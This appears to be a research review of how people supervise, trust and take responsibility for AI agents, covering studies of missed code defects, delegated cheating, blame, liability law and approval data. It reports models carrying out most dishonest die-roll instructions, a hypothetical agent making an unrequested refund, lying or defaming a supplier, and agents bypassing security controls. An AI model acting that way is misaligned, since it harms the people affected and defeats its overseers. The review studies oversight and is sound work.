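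The experiment has a bigger problem as evidence about authorship, because the switch changed two things at once. The argument now seemed to come from someone else, and it also contradicted the answer participants believed they had given. Trouche and colleagues themselves argue that people check an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, even if someone else made the argument, and more thoroughly when they disagree. Participants may therefore have been critical because they disagreed, and the change of author may have contributed little.

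Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that suggests the same thing. Researchers gave people equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect how people judged the arguments. The experiment compared two outside sources, so it doesn't rule out that people judge their own arguments differently. But if agreement matters most, seeing the agent's name on an email would not make the owner more critical of it, as long as it said what they wanted to hear. If the owner had read as far as the refund, they would have questioned it under either name.

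### Missing mistakes in an agent's code

Neither line of research involves checking an agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks.

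The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and could miss errors. Before handing in the code, participants could read and edit it, try it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time. In another task, the code wrongly merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended, and only one participant in twelve fixed it.

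Participants were usually confident even when they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. They were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked than whether they had checked enough. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness nearly a full point higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed.

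Most of the failures happened even though participants had done some checking of their own. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but what they did was often too general to help, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. They tested something specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but did not realise what it meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed the defect in the other 26, and fixed two more defects without such a test.

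Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure made people more vigilant, but that this faded after a single success. When a silent defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 out of 24 (50%). When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed 1 out of 11 (9%). The researchers call this evidence suggestive because only six people were in the second group.

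Participants who had not yet met an obvious failure in that round of three tasks fixed 39% of the silent defects. If the extra vigilance had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Either a success after a failure makes people unusually trusting, or the 9% was largely due to chance. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers allowed for how hard each task was, but the study had too few people to show which explanation is right.

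Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who often delegated long tasks to agents did not check more thoroughly or find more defects than people who rarely did. People may therefore learn little about supervising agents from delegating to them, especially if they never find out about the errors they missed.

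After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though some of this may have come from practice. In the second round, they were better at recognising defects but did not check more often. Their confidence hardly changed.

### Explanations that do not involve authorship

Dissanayake and colleagues discuss the gap between writing code and being responsible for it, and one interviewee worried about letting something else act on their behalf. But they did not measure the sense of agency or ask participants whose code they felt it was. Participants had just asked the agent to write the code and seen it appear in the file, so they can hardly have been confused about who wrote it, yet they missed 61% of the silent defects. People can therefore miss most of an agent's subtle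 errors without doubting who wrote the code, so a high miss rate alone is not evidence of such doubt.

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants might still have felt that the code was partly theirs. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, programmers who used ChatGPT considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% among those who used web search. Only two of the 29 people in the ChatGPT group claimed to be the sole author of their code. If Dissanayake and colleagues' participants felt similarly, some may have been lenient towards code they considered partly their own, while others may have lost interest in code that seemed to belong to the agent. The published results don't distinguish these two groups or show that either existed.

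Simpler explanations fit at least as well. One is automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely because it has usually been right. Psychologists had described this in aviation and similar fields decades before AI agents existed. An interviewee in the researchers' preliminary study of 12 AI users described it: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This person knew who was doing the work and had stopped checking because the work was good. Checking less can be sensible if the agent is reliable enough and mistakes do little harm.

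Complacent users and users who disown the work can behave alike, but a complacent user expects the result to be right, while one who disowns it may have no view because they do not see it as their concern. The high confidence of people who missed defects fits complacency, or leniency towards their own work, better than indifference. It is not strong evidence, because people may also give high ratings out of habit, or because they have handed in the task and want to believe it went well.

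The out-of-the-loop problem is another long-established explanation. When a machine takes over a task, the person supervising it loses track of what is happening and finds it harder to step in. They may also lose the practice that would help them recognise a fault. This probably mattered less in the experiment than it would in real work, because each task involved one short function and participants had the requirements at hand. It matters much more for the business owner, who has not followed the correspondence and may not know that the supplier asked for the money back. Even an owner who knew exactly who wrote what would have to read the earlier emails to see why the refund was a mistake.

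Lack of skill clearly explains some of the failures, such as the four cases in which participants found the defect but could not fix it. Lack of effort probably explains others. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Participants who fixed the defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but this difference overstates the value of careful checking because it includes the time spent on repairs.

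In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never ran a test aimed at the task's particular requirements, so they had no evidence to make them doubt the code. They may not have looked further because they felt detached from the code, because they felt attached to it, or because the automatic checks had passed. One participant said they had assumed the solution was correct once the tests passed. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces could show which requirements remain untested. This would help whichever explanation is right.

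*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more confident that it was secure. This result is also ambiguous, because the people with the assistant may have trusted it too much, or they may have treated its code as their own and judged it less critically.

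### Changing the name on the work

No published experiment seems to have labeled an agent's work as either the reviewer's own or the agent's and compared how many errors people found under each label. The study by Trouche and colleagues comes closest to comparing people's own work with someone else's, but it used logical arguments, and it changed whether people agreed with an argument when it changed the apparent author. Studies of code review have changed the apparent author while keeping the code the same, but they compare code attributed to another person with code attributed to a machine.

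The most relevant of these is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), by Singh and colleagues, because it measured whether people accepted bad work. The researchers asked 385 developers to review a set of code changes and decide whether to accept a suggested revision. They labeled the suggestion as coming from a human or an AI, and varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the suggestion was correct. Developers accepted more incorrect suggestions when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect.

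That result is evidence against the idea that people generally scrutinise work less because a machine did it, but it does not rule out a moderate effect. If half of the developers saw each label and about half made the wrong decision, a study of this size could reliably detect only a difference in error rate of about 14 percentage points or more. The result also provides little evidence about overclaiming, since neither label suggested that the reviewer had written the code.

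Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, ran a larger study with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. The researchers varied whether the author was junior or senior and whether they had used AI. Saying that the author had used AI did not detectably change how engineers rated the code or its author, or how many comments they left. Nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves, so they may not have found it unusual.

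The engineers did rate identical code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior colleague had written it, but they left about as many comments as they did for a junior author. Who people think wrote something can therefore change their opinion of it without visibly changing how many problems they raise. But Butler and colleagues did not report how many of the bugs the engineers found, and a comment may have nothing to do with a bug. The researchers also did not check whether every engineer noticed the AI label, which was in a short message accompanying the code.

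Two smaller experiments did find effects. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted code changes less often if they thought a machine had written them. The difference was small, and the supposed author was an automatic repair tool from before the era of language models. The lower acceptance rate also doesn't show that the students found more errors, since they may have rejected good changes too.

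The other study, by Tang and colleagues, gives the best evidence that a label can improve checking. They asked 28 students to repair code and told only some of them that a language model had written it. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents (2026)*, those who knew searched and verified more, but also had a higher mental workload. Rahman and colleagues add that disclosure improved some aspects of performance. One would expect the opposite if people lost interest in work once they learned that it wasn't human. But the students had to repair the code themselves, which gave them a reason to care about it that a busy owner skimming sent emails may not have.

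Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving a change written by AI than one written by a person. This is hard to reconcile with the lack of a label effect in the two large experiments. Reviewers may overestimate their own strictness, or they may be stricter only when they have a reason beyond the label, such as an unusually large change or one that nobody can explain. *Who Pays the Review Cost? (2026)* calls for controlled studies of how reviewing AI-written code affects people's fatigue, calibration and tendency to defer to machines.

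A direct test would give people messages that an agent had written in their account, some of them containing mistakes, and vary only whether each message appeared under the user's name or the agent's. The possible causes of missed errors lead to different predictions:

| Main cause of missed errors | Effect of showing the agent's name instead of the user's |
|---|---|
| Leniency towards one's own work | People catch more errors |
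| Lack of interest in work that seems to be the agent's | People catch fewer errors |
| Complacency about an agent that has been reliable | People catch fewer errors |
| Lack of skill, or checks that cannot expose the error | No difference |

Researchers could separate complacency from lack of interest by also varying how often the agent had been right before. If complacency is the cause, the effect of the agent's name should shrink or reverse after the agent makes several obvious mistakes. People who regard the messages as none of their business would have less reason to change.

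Even if users caught the same number of errors on average under each name, the result would be hard to interpret. If the agent's name made half the users more critical and the other half less interested, the two effects would cancel out. The researchers would therefore also have to ask each person who had decided what, and compare the answers with the errors that person caught.

People who have just watched an agent write a message are unlikely to mistake it for their own, even if it carries their name. A better test would have people write half of the messages themselves and review the whole set a week later. Zindulka and colleagues found that a week after sharing a task with a chatbot, people often no longer know which ideas were theirs and which were the chatbot's.

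## Whether people take responsibility for what their agents do

If the business owner does notice that the agent agreed to the refund, they may feel guilty for giving it access to the mailbox, or feel that the concession had nothing to do with them. Whatever they feel, they may write to the supplier and put things right, or quietly refuse to pay. The supplier may blame the owner, the agent or the company that built it. A court may find the owner liable regardless of how anyone feels.

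Researchers have mostly studied conduct, blame and feelings of responsibility in separate experiments, and each is a poor predictor of the others. In the command experiments, for instance, people who ordered electric shocks readily said they were responsible for them but ordered them anyway.

### Cheating through vague instructions

The best evidence on conduct is about cheating. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine can do it for them. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result, earning one US cent per point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person would earn 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a six would earn 60 cents.

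In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to leave the reports to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways:

| Arrangement | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
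| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. The rates among those who delegated were nearly the same. About half chose to delegate whether or not they could give vague instructions, although the researchers had expected vague instructions to make delegation more common. People did not seem to seek out an excuse to cheat, but many used the one that vague instructions gave them.

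Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort people feel when cheating makes them see themselves as dishonest or look dishonest to others. Someone who writes rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a one as a six, whereas someone who turns the dial towards profit only sets a goal and leaves the machine to work out how to meet it. The person using the dial can say afterwards, perhaps sincerely, that they never asked it to lie. This lets people disown the lie before it happens, even if they are clear about who did what.

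The arrangements differed in vagueness, but also in whether the experimenters suggested a way to cheat. The dial had "maximize profit" at one end, and one of the three sets of training data reported a six every time. Some participants may have taken these options as permission. People who wrote rules or reported the rolls themselves got no such suggestion.

Careless answers are a less convincing explanation. If people had chosen at random among the dial's seven settings, and only the accuracy end counted as honest, about 14% would have looked honest, which is close to the real figure. But only about 14% would have chosen the profit end. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent.

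Vagueness also cannot explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, since they had to state their lies in full. The drop, which surprised the researchers, may have occurred because people writing rules had to decide to cheat only once, whereas people reporting for themselves faced the decision after every roll. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about moral emotions but found no clear pattern. The experiments therefore show that people behave differently when they delegate, but not that they feel less responsible.

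Instructions in ordinary language can be as vague as the dial or as explicit as the rules. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write such instructions for both a human and a machine. The participants classified 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating, about the same as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. The freedom to be vague therefore does not by itself lead most people to cheat.

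The researchers also found no evidence in this task that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a later study, participants reported earnings subject to a tax for the Red Cross. They intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. The difference is real but small, which suggests that the form of the instruction matters more than whether a machine or a human receives it.

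Independent human raters classified 40% of the same die-roll instructions as requests to cheat, a larger share than the writers did, mainly because the raters saw more requests for partial cheating. The language model GPT-4 classified 26% as requests to cheat, close to the writers' own figure. The writers may have understated what they wanted, or the raters may have read too much into loose wording. Either way, people who consider their vague instructions innocent can't count on others to agree.

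The experiments also tested whether machines would follow people's instructions. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest instructions, while human helpers carried out 42%, even though they could earn a bonus by complying. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly complied as well. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, was better at preventing it than general reminders about honesty. These models are now outdated, so their results don't show how often a current agent would refuse. The comparison with humans is still useful because an assistant who balks at a dishonest request makes the other person face what they have asked for.

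The owner who wrote "sort out the supplier problem" was probably in a hurry. But if the agent had won the dispute by inventing a damaged delivery, the owner would have profited from a lie they never requested, and could easily have avoided asking how the agent won. Köbis and colleagues did not study what people do after discovering such a lie, such as whether they admit it or return the money.

### Feeling less responsible when the machine decides

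In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible 274 people felt while overseeing a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six to choose from and others with only four, two or one. On the last flight, the drone crashed whichever action they picked. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the sentence "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

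People who had only one action to select felt less responsible than those who had two or more, among whom the number of actions made no reliable difference. Those with one action also agreed less that they had caused the crash or could have foreseen it. Every group rated the AI's developer about equally responsible, so people with one action did not shift the blame to the developer. Faas and colleagues summarise the ratings of the AI as unchanged too, but their detailed results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

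The lower ratings were fairly accurate, even though they look like disowning responsibility. Participants with a single action could only accept the AI's choice or do nothing. Those with more options misjudged their part, since they felt more responsible for a crash that none of those options would have prevented. They could not have known this and probably assumed that another action would have worked.

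Feeling responsible is therefore an unreliable sign that someone had control, and designers could exploit this. Faas and colleagues warn against "pseudo-choices", options that make no real difference but leave the overseer feeling that the decision was theirs.

An approval button also gives the user a single proposal to accept or reject, but a user who approves the refund email has less of an excuse than the drone's overseers, because rejecting the email would have stopped the refund. The overseers could not save the drone by rejecting the only available action.

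People may also feel less accountable when an AI takes the initiative. In *The New Social Image*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting in which a talking device called TAI advised the team leader. TAI gave either good or poor advice, and either spoke only when addressed or kept volunteering suggestions. Half the participants had supervisory jobs and answered as if they were the leader. The other half, who reported to a supervisor, judged the leader as members of the team. Among other things, both groups rated the leader's accountability, defined as a sense of duty and responsibility, from 1 to 7.

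When TAI gave good advice, the average rating fell if it also took the initiative, from 5.72 to 4.53 among people answering as the leader and from 5.37 to 4.16 among those judging the leader. When the advice was poor, TAI's initiative made almost no difference, apparently because the leader still had to correct it and make the decisions. If the same is true of agents, people will feel least accountable for those good enough to act without asking.

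However, this evidence is weak. Participants watched a scripted meeting instead of working with an AI, and TAI showed initiative partly by interrupting people. The meetings dealt with everyday matters such as holiday plans, so the leader had no serious mistake to answer for.

### Blaming the human more than the AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite. Across four studies, a total of 1,801 participants considered a two-member team that processed bank loans. One member was human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. An investigation found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants did not learn which member had caused it. They divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more to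 the first human. That human was the participant in some versions and an employee they read about in others.

| Study | Whom the participant judged | Responsibility with an AI partner | Responsibility with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
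| 4 | Themselves | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI, even when they were the human in question. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous, confined to the role and limits others have set for it. In the second study, perceived autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, so they cannot be sure it was a cause. How much of a mind the AI seemed to have did not explain the effect.

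In the fourth study, some participants imagined being on the team and others judged an employee called Jo. When the partner was an AI, people took 56 points themselves but gave Jo 64. Having an AI as a partner still raised both ratings by about the same amount, 10 points for themselves and 9 for Jo. A tendency to blame others who work with AI but excuse oneself therefore doesn't explain the conflict with the drone experiment. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, too, people answering as the leader and people judging the leader agreed that accountability fell when a competent AI took the initiative.

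The studies probably got conflicting results because they compared different things. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. Faas and colleagues varied how much choice people had when working with the same kind of AI, and Ghosh and colleagues compared a restrained AI with an eager one. People might take more responsibility when working with an AI than with a human partner, but take less as the AI leaves them less to decide.

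The explanation based on autonomy predicts this, because people should put more of the blame on an AI that plainly acts on its own judgement. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether their effect reverses when an AI has broad delegated authority. An agent that can act freely in someone's mailbox has such authority, so their findings may not apply to it.

The way people gave their answers also matters. On the slider, every point taken from the AI went to the human. Someone who thinks software cannot be responsible would have to push the slider towards the human, even if they saw little wrong with what the human did. The drone's overseers rated each party on a separate scale, so they could rate their own responsibility lower without rating anyone else's higher.

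Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies also had nothing to lose by accepting blame for an imaginary error, while a real loan officer might lose their job. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only what people said, not whether they would report a mistake, apologise or compensate anyone. They did not register their plans in advance, although they found the same effect in all four studies.

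Accepting blame in this way is compatible with not overclaiming, since the owner can do it without believing that the decision was their own. The owner could say "the agent wrote it, but I should have checked", which accepts responsibility and is accurate about authorship.

### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the blame falls on a person who could have done little to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in 2019, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

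SmarterArticles applies the idea to workers whose employers name them as the "owner" of an agent. These workers sign off on systems they did not design, cannot fully inspect and have little power to stop. If something goes wrong, the organisation knows whom to call, but that person may never have been in control. SmarterArticles also describes an interview study in which 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management had to explain and defend decisions that AI systems had made.

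Nyilasy and colleagues' results suggest one way this could happen, since people who had no idea who had made the error still blamed the human more. The researchers argue that an even split would have been right, but the results do not prove that blaming the human more was unfair. On the usual philosophical view, which Faas and colleagues describe, only humans can be morally responsible, so there is a case for giving the AI no share of the blame. The more serious unfairness may be that participants could not use the slider to blame the bank that set up the team or the company that built the AI, the parties that a moral crumple zone protects.

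Whether someone is in a moral crumple zone depends on how much they could do and how much they knew. According to Faas and colleagues, philosophers usually hold people morally responsible only if they contributed to the outcome and understood enough about the situation. The business owner clearly contributed, having chosen the agent, connected it to the mailbox and let it send messages without approval. They may not have known how readily the agent makes concessions, but they could have found out or limited what it was allowed to do.

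Elish had in mind something much closer to an employee whose company makes them run the agent from their own account and expects them to approve hundreds of messages a day. The supplier could not tell the two cases apart, because the email carries a person's name either way. Records that separate the agent's actions from the user's could help the employee show what they had decided themselves.

People who did have control can also use the agent's autonomy as an excuse. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of an international panel of AI experts agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One of them, the software executive Amit Shah, said the phrase "autonomous decision makers" allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Naming a responsible person prevents a company from blaming its software, but may lead it to blame an employee instead. A fair arrangement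 would also give that person the time, information and authority to stop the agent.

### What the law says about the user

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, people sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue in their defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it narrow.

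The section removes one defense but does not make users liable for everything their agents do. A defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable. The California Legislature notes in its analysis of the bill that people in the state were already responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property.

Suppose the owner's agent tried to gain an advantage in the dispute by falsely telling other customers that the supplier was a fraud. If the supplier sued, the owner could not defend themselves by saying the agent acted on its own. They could argue that nobody would have expected an instruction about a supplier problem to lead to this. The supplier might reply that it was careless to give an agent access to a full mailbox and a five-word instruction without requiring it to get approval. The vague instructions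 that may make it easier to cheat with a clear conscience could therefore count against the user in court.

If the owner refused to pay the refund, the supplier would be complaining about a broken promise. A court would first have to decide whether an email the owner never saw could bind the business, which Section 1714.46 does not settle.

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Its joint statement *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, published on October 30, 2026, sets out how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, an earlier DRCF paper for organisations makes clear that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence, because an organisation's legal duties stay the same however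 autonomous its agent is. That does not settle when a private individual is liable for what a personal agent does.

The earlier paper also describes a "many hands problem". One company may supply the model, another may build the agent and a third may deploy it, which makes it harder to determine who is liable for the harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop the models. If those companies are harder to sue than users, the law itself could help create a moral crumple zone, with the user as the easiest person to hold liable.

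## What usage data and incidents show about trust and supervision

If the supplier took the refund dispute to court, its lawyer would probably ask how closely the business owner had been watching the agent. Companies that run agents can partly measure how closely their users as a group supervise the agents, because their logs record what people approve, refuse and interrupt. The logs don't record whose work people think the output is, so they are better evidence about supervision and trust than about authorship. The main evidence about what happens when supervision fails is a handful of incidents that became news.

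### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how often users let the company's coding agent, Claude Code, act without asking permission. At the time, Claude Code asked before each action unless the user told it not to. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

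Beginners with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic thinks people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, oversight has become selective, and it may even have improved, since experienced users should know better where problems start.

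A more worrying interpretation is that experienced users have stopped checking most of what the agent does, and that their extra interruptions replace only a small part of that checking. Interrupting works only if the user is watching at the right moment, whereas approving each action lets them stop a bad one before it happens.

Users often interrupted for reasons other than correcting the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had already got enough help. Experienced users interrupted 9% of turns, so if they interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they corrected the agent or gave it missing context in only about 3% of turns (0.32 × 9%).

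The comparison between beginners and experienced users also involves different people. Anthropic counted only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who had poor results with the agent early on probably never reached 750 sessions. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from these users dropping out rather than from users coming to trust the agent more.

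Anthropic's figures for its own staff look more like calibrated trust, since people relied on the agent more as it improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But an average can't show whether they reduced supervision only where the agent had improved or everywhere.

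Businesses that build their own agents on Claude supervised them less on harder tasks. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The refund email is one of these actions, so interrupting the agent after it is sent would not help.

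### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The second figure supports the idea of selective oversight, because people seem to save their attention for the decisions that shape the rest of the work. Plans are also easier to judge, since a user can tell whether a plan matches what they want, whereas a single command may mean little to them. Some rejections probably meant only that the user wanted to add something, not that the plan was faulty.

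Neither percentage measures how well people supervise. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user refuses 30, which gives an approval rate of 97%. A careful user could refuse all 20 dangerous requests and 10 harmless ones, while a user who refused at random would stop an average of only 0.6 dangerous requests (20 × 0.03). Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

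In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment, where a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request at some point in each session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. For comparison, Claude Code users refuse 3% of all requests. They are a different group from the testers, but a 5% refusal rate for clearly dangerous commands suggests that the testers' approval gave almost no protection that late in a session.

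This experiment is good evidence that people stop reading when they have to approve one small action after another. It is weaker evidence about experienced users working on their own projects. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that an experiment would not let them destroy anything. Unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point, the testers who had already handled 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. The experiment also left out users who are supposed to oversee selectively, by letting the agent run and interrupting it when they see a problem.

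Anthropic used these results to justify auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose the mode themselves and may do so based on the task.

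Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product is safe with less supervision. Simon Willison, a programmer with no such interest, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that the automated check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands (Willison, 2026). Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier approval rate of 93%. That figure and the 97% may not measure the same thing, so the difference is not evidence that people have become less careful.

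To tell whether oversight has become selective or has eroded, researchers would need a record of the agent's real errors, compiled by someone other than the user and covering the same people for months. If oversight has become selective, experienced users should catch at least as large a share of the serious errors as they did as beginners, while letting more trivial ones pass. If it has eroded, that share should fall even though they interrupt more often. The researchers would also have to track how many errors the agent makes, because a better agent leaves fewer to catch.

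Usage figures are becoming harder to read as signs of trust. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise. According to the company's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in a similar mode lead to an interruption. In the logs, a beginner who has never opened the settings now looks as trusting as an expert who considered the choice.

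### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents submitted to GitHub projects in 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten of these changes. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, it rose by 14.5 percentage points. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

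Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, meaning that reviewers got into the habit of inspecting less. They argue that people with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but keep inspecting as closely, and they take the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers did not. This argument is not very convincing, because checking less is a normal part of trusting something for good reason. Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, however closely they read it. The companies behind the agents updated them during the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the code improved.

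If the reviewers' attention did slip, it was probably not because they thought of the code as their own, since the changes came from agents and the reviewers' job was to check other contributors' work. They may have felt that an agent's code was not their concern, which would be closer to disowning it, but nobody asked them.

### Trust that rests on visible errors

People can adjust their trust only to errors they notice. In one part of their study, Mittal and colleagues had 73 experienced users read descriptions of agent failures, and found that more participants had experienced the kinds they thought were easier to notice. An agent had given in to 15 of 17 participants when the evidence was against them. For the two kinds of failure that participants rated most severe, only 5 of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 had known one to expose private information.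 The others may not have had these failures happen to them, or may not have noticed when they did. Users who didn't notice will trust the agent more than it deserves.

People who had experienced a particular kind of failure considered it less serious than people who only thought it could happen, and they were less discouraged from delegating. One participant had thrown away the agent's changes and redone the work by hand, yet called the failure only slightly serious. Experienced users may have learned to contain such failures, in which case their calm is justified. But the researchers recruited people who still delegated often, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up delegating because of a failure.

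*Blame My AI Agent* (2026), by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, shows how trust can grow without much evidence. Siegler describes letting AI agents sort his email and tell him what needs an answer. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but after a few months he felt comfortable stopping. He is now unlikely to learn what the agents miss unless the sender complains. His one safeguard, perhaps accidental, is that he is testing three agents on the same inbox, so a message that one overlooks may appear in another's summary.

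Siegler doesn't let the agents write for him, because he wants to know what people are being told in his name. He is strict about outgoing messages but relaxed about incoming ones. He ends by joking that anyone still waiting for a reply should blame his AI agent. This is also an example of disowning, since he was the one who decided to stop checking.

### Regretting an email one asked for

The students in *Assistant or Actor?* trusted an agent less, and had a stronger wish for it to ask before acting, when it sent a message in their name. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. When it emailed a professor to ask for clarification, they rated their trust in it at 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 5 and their wish to be asked first at 4.65. On the other four tasks, which included finding a deadline and comparing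 internship offers, trust averaged between 3.80 and 3.95 and the wish to be asked between 2.40 and 2.85.

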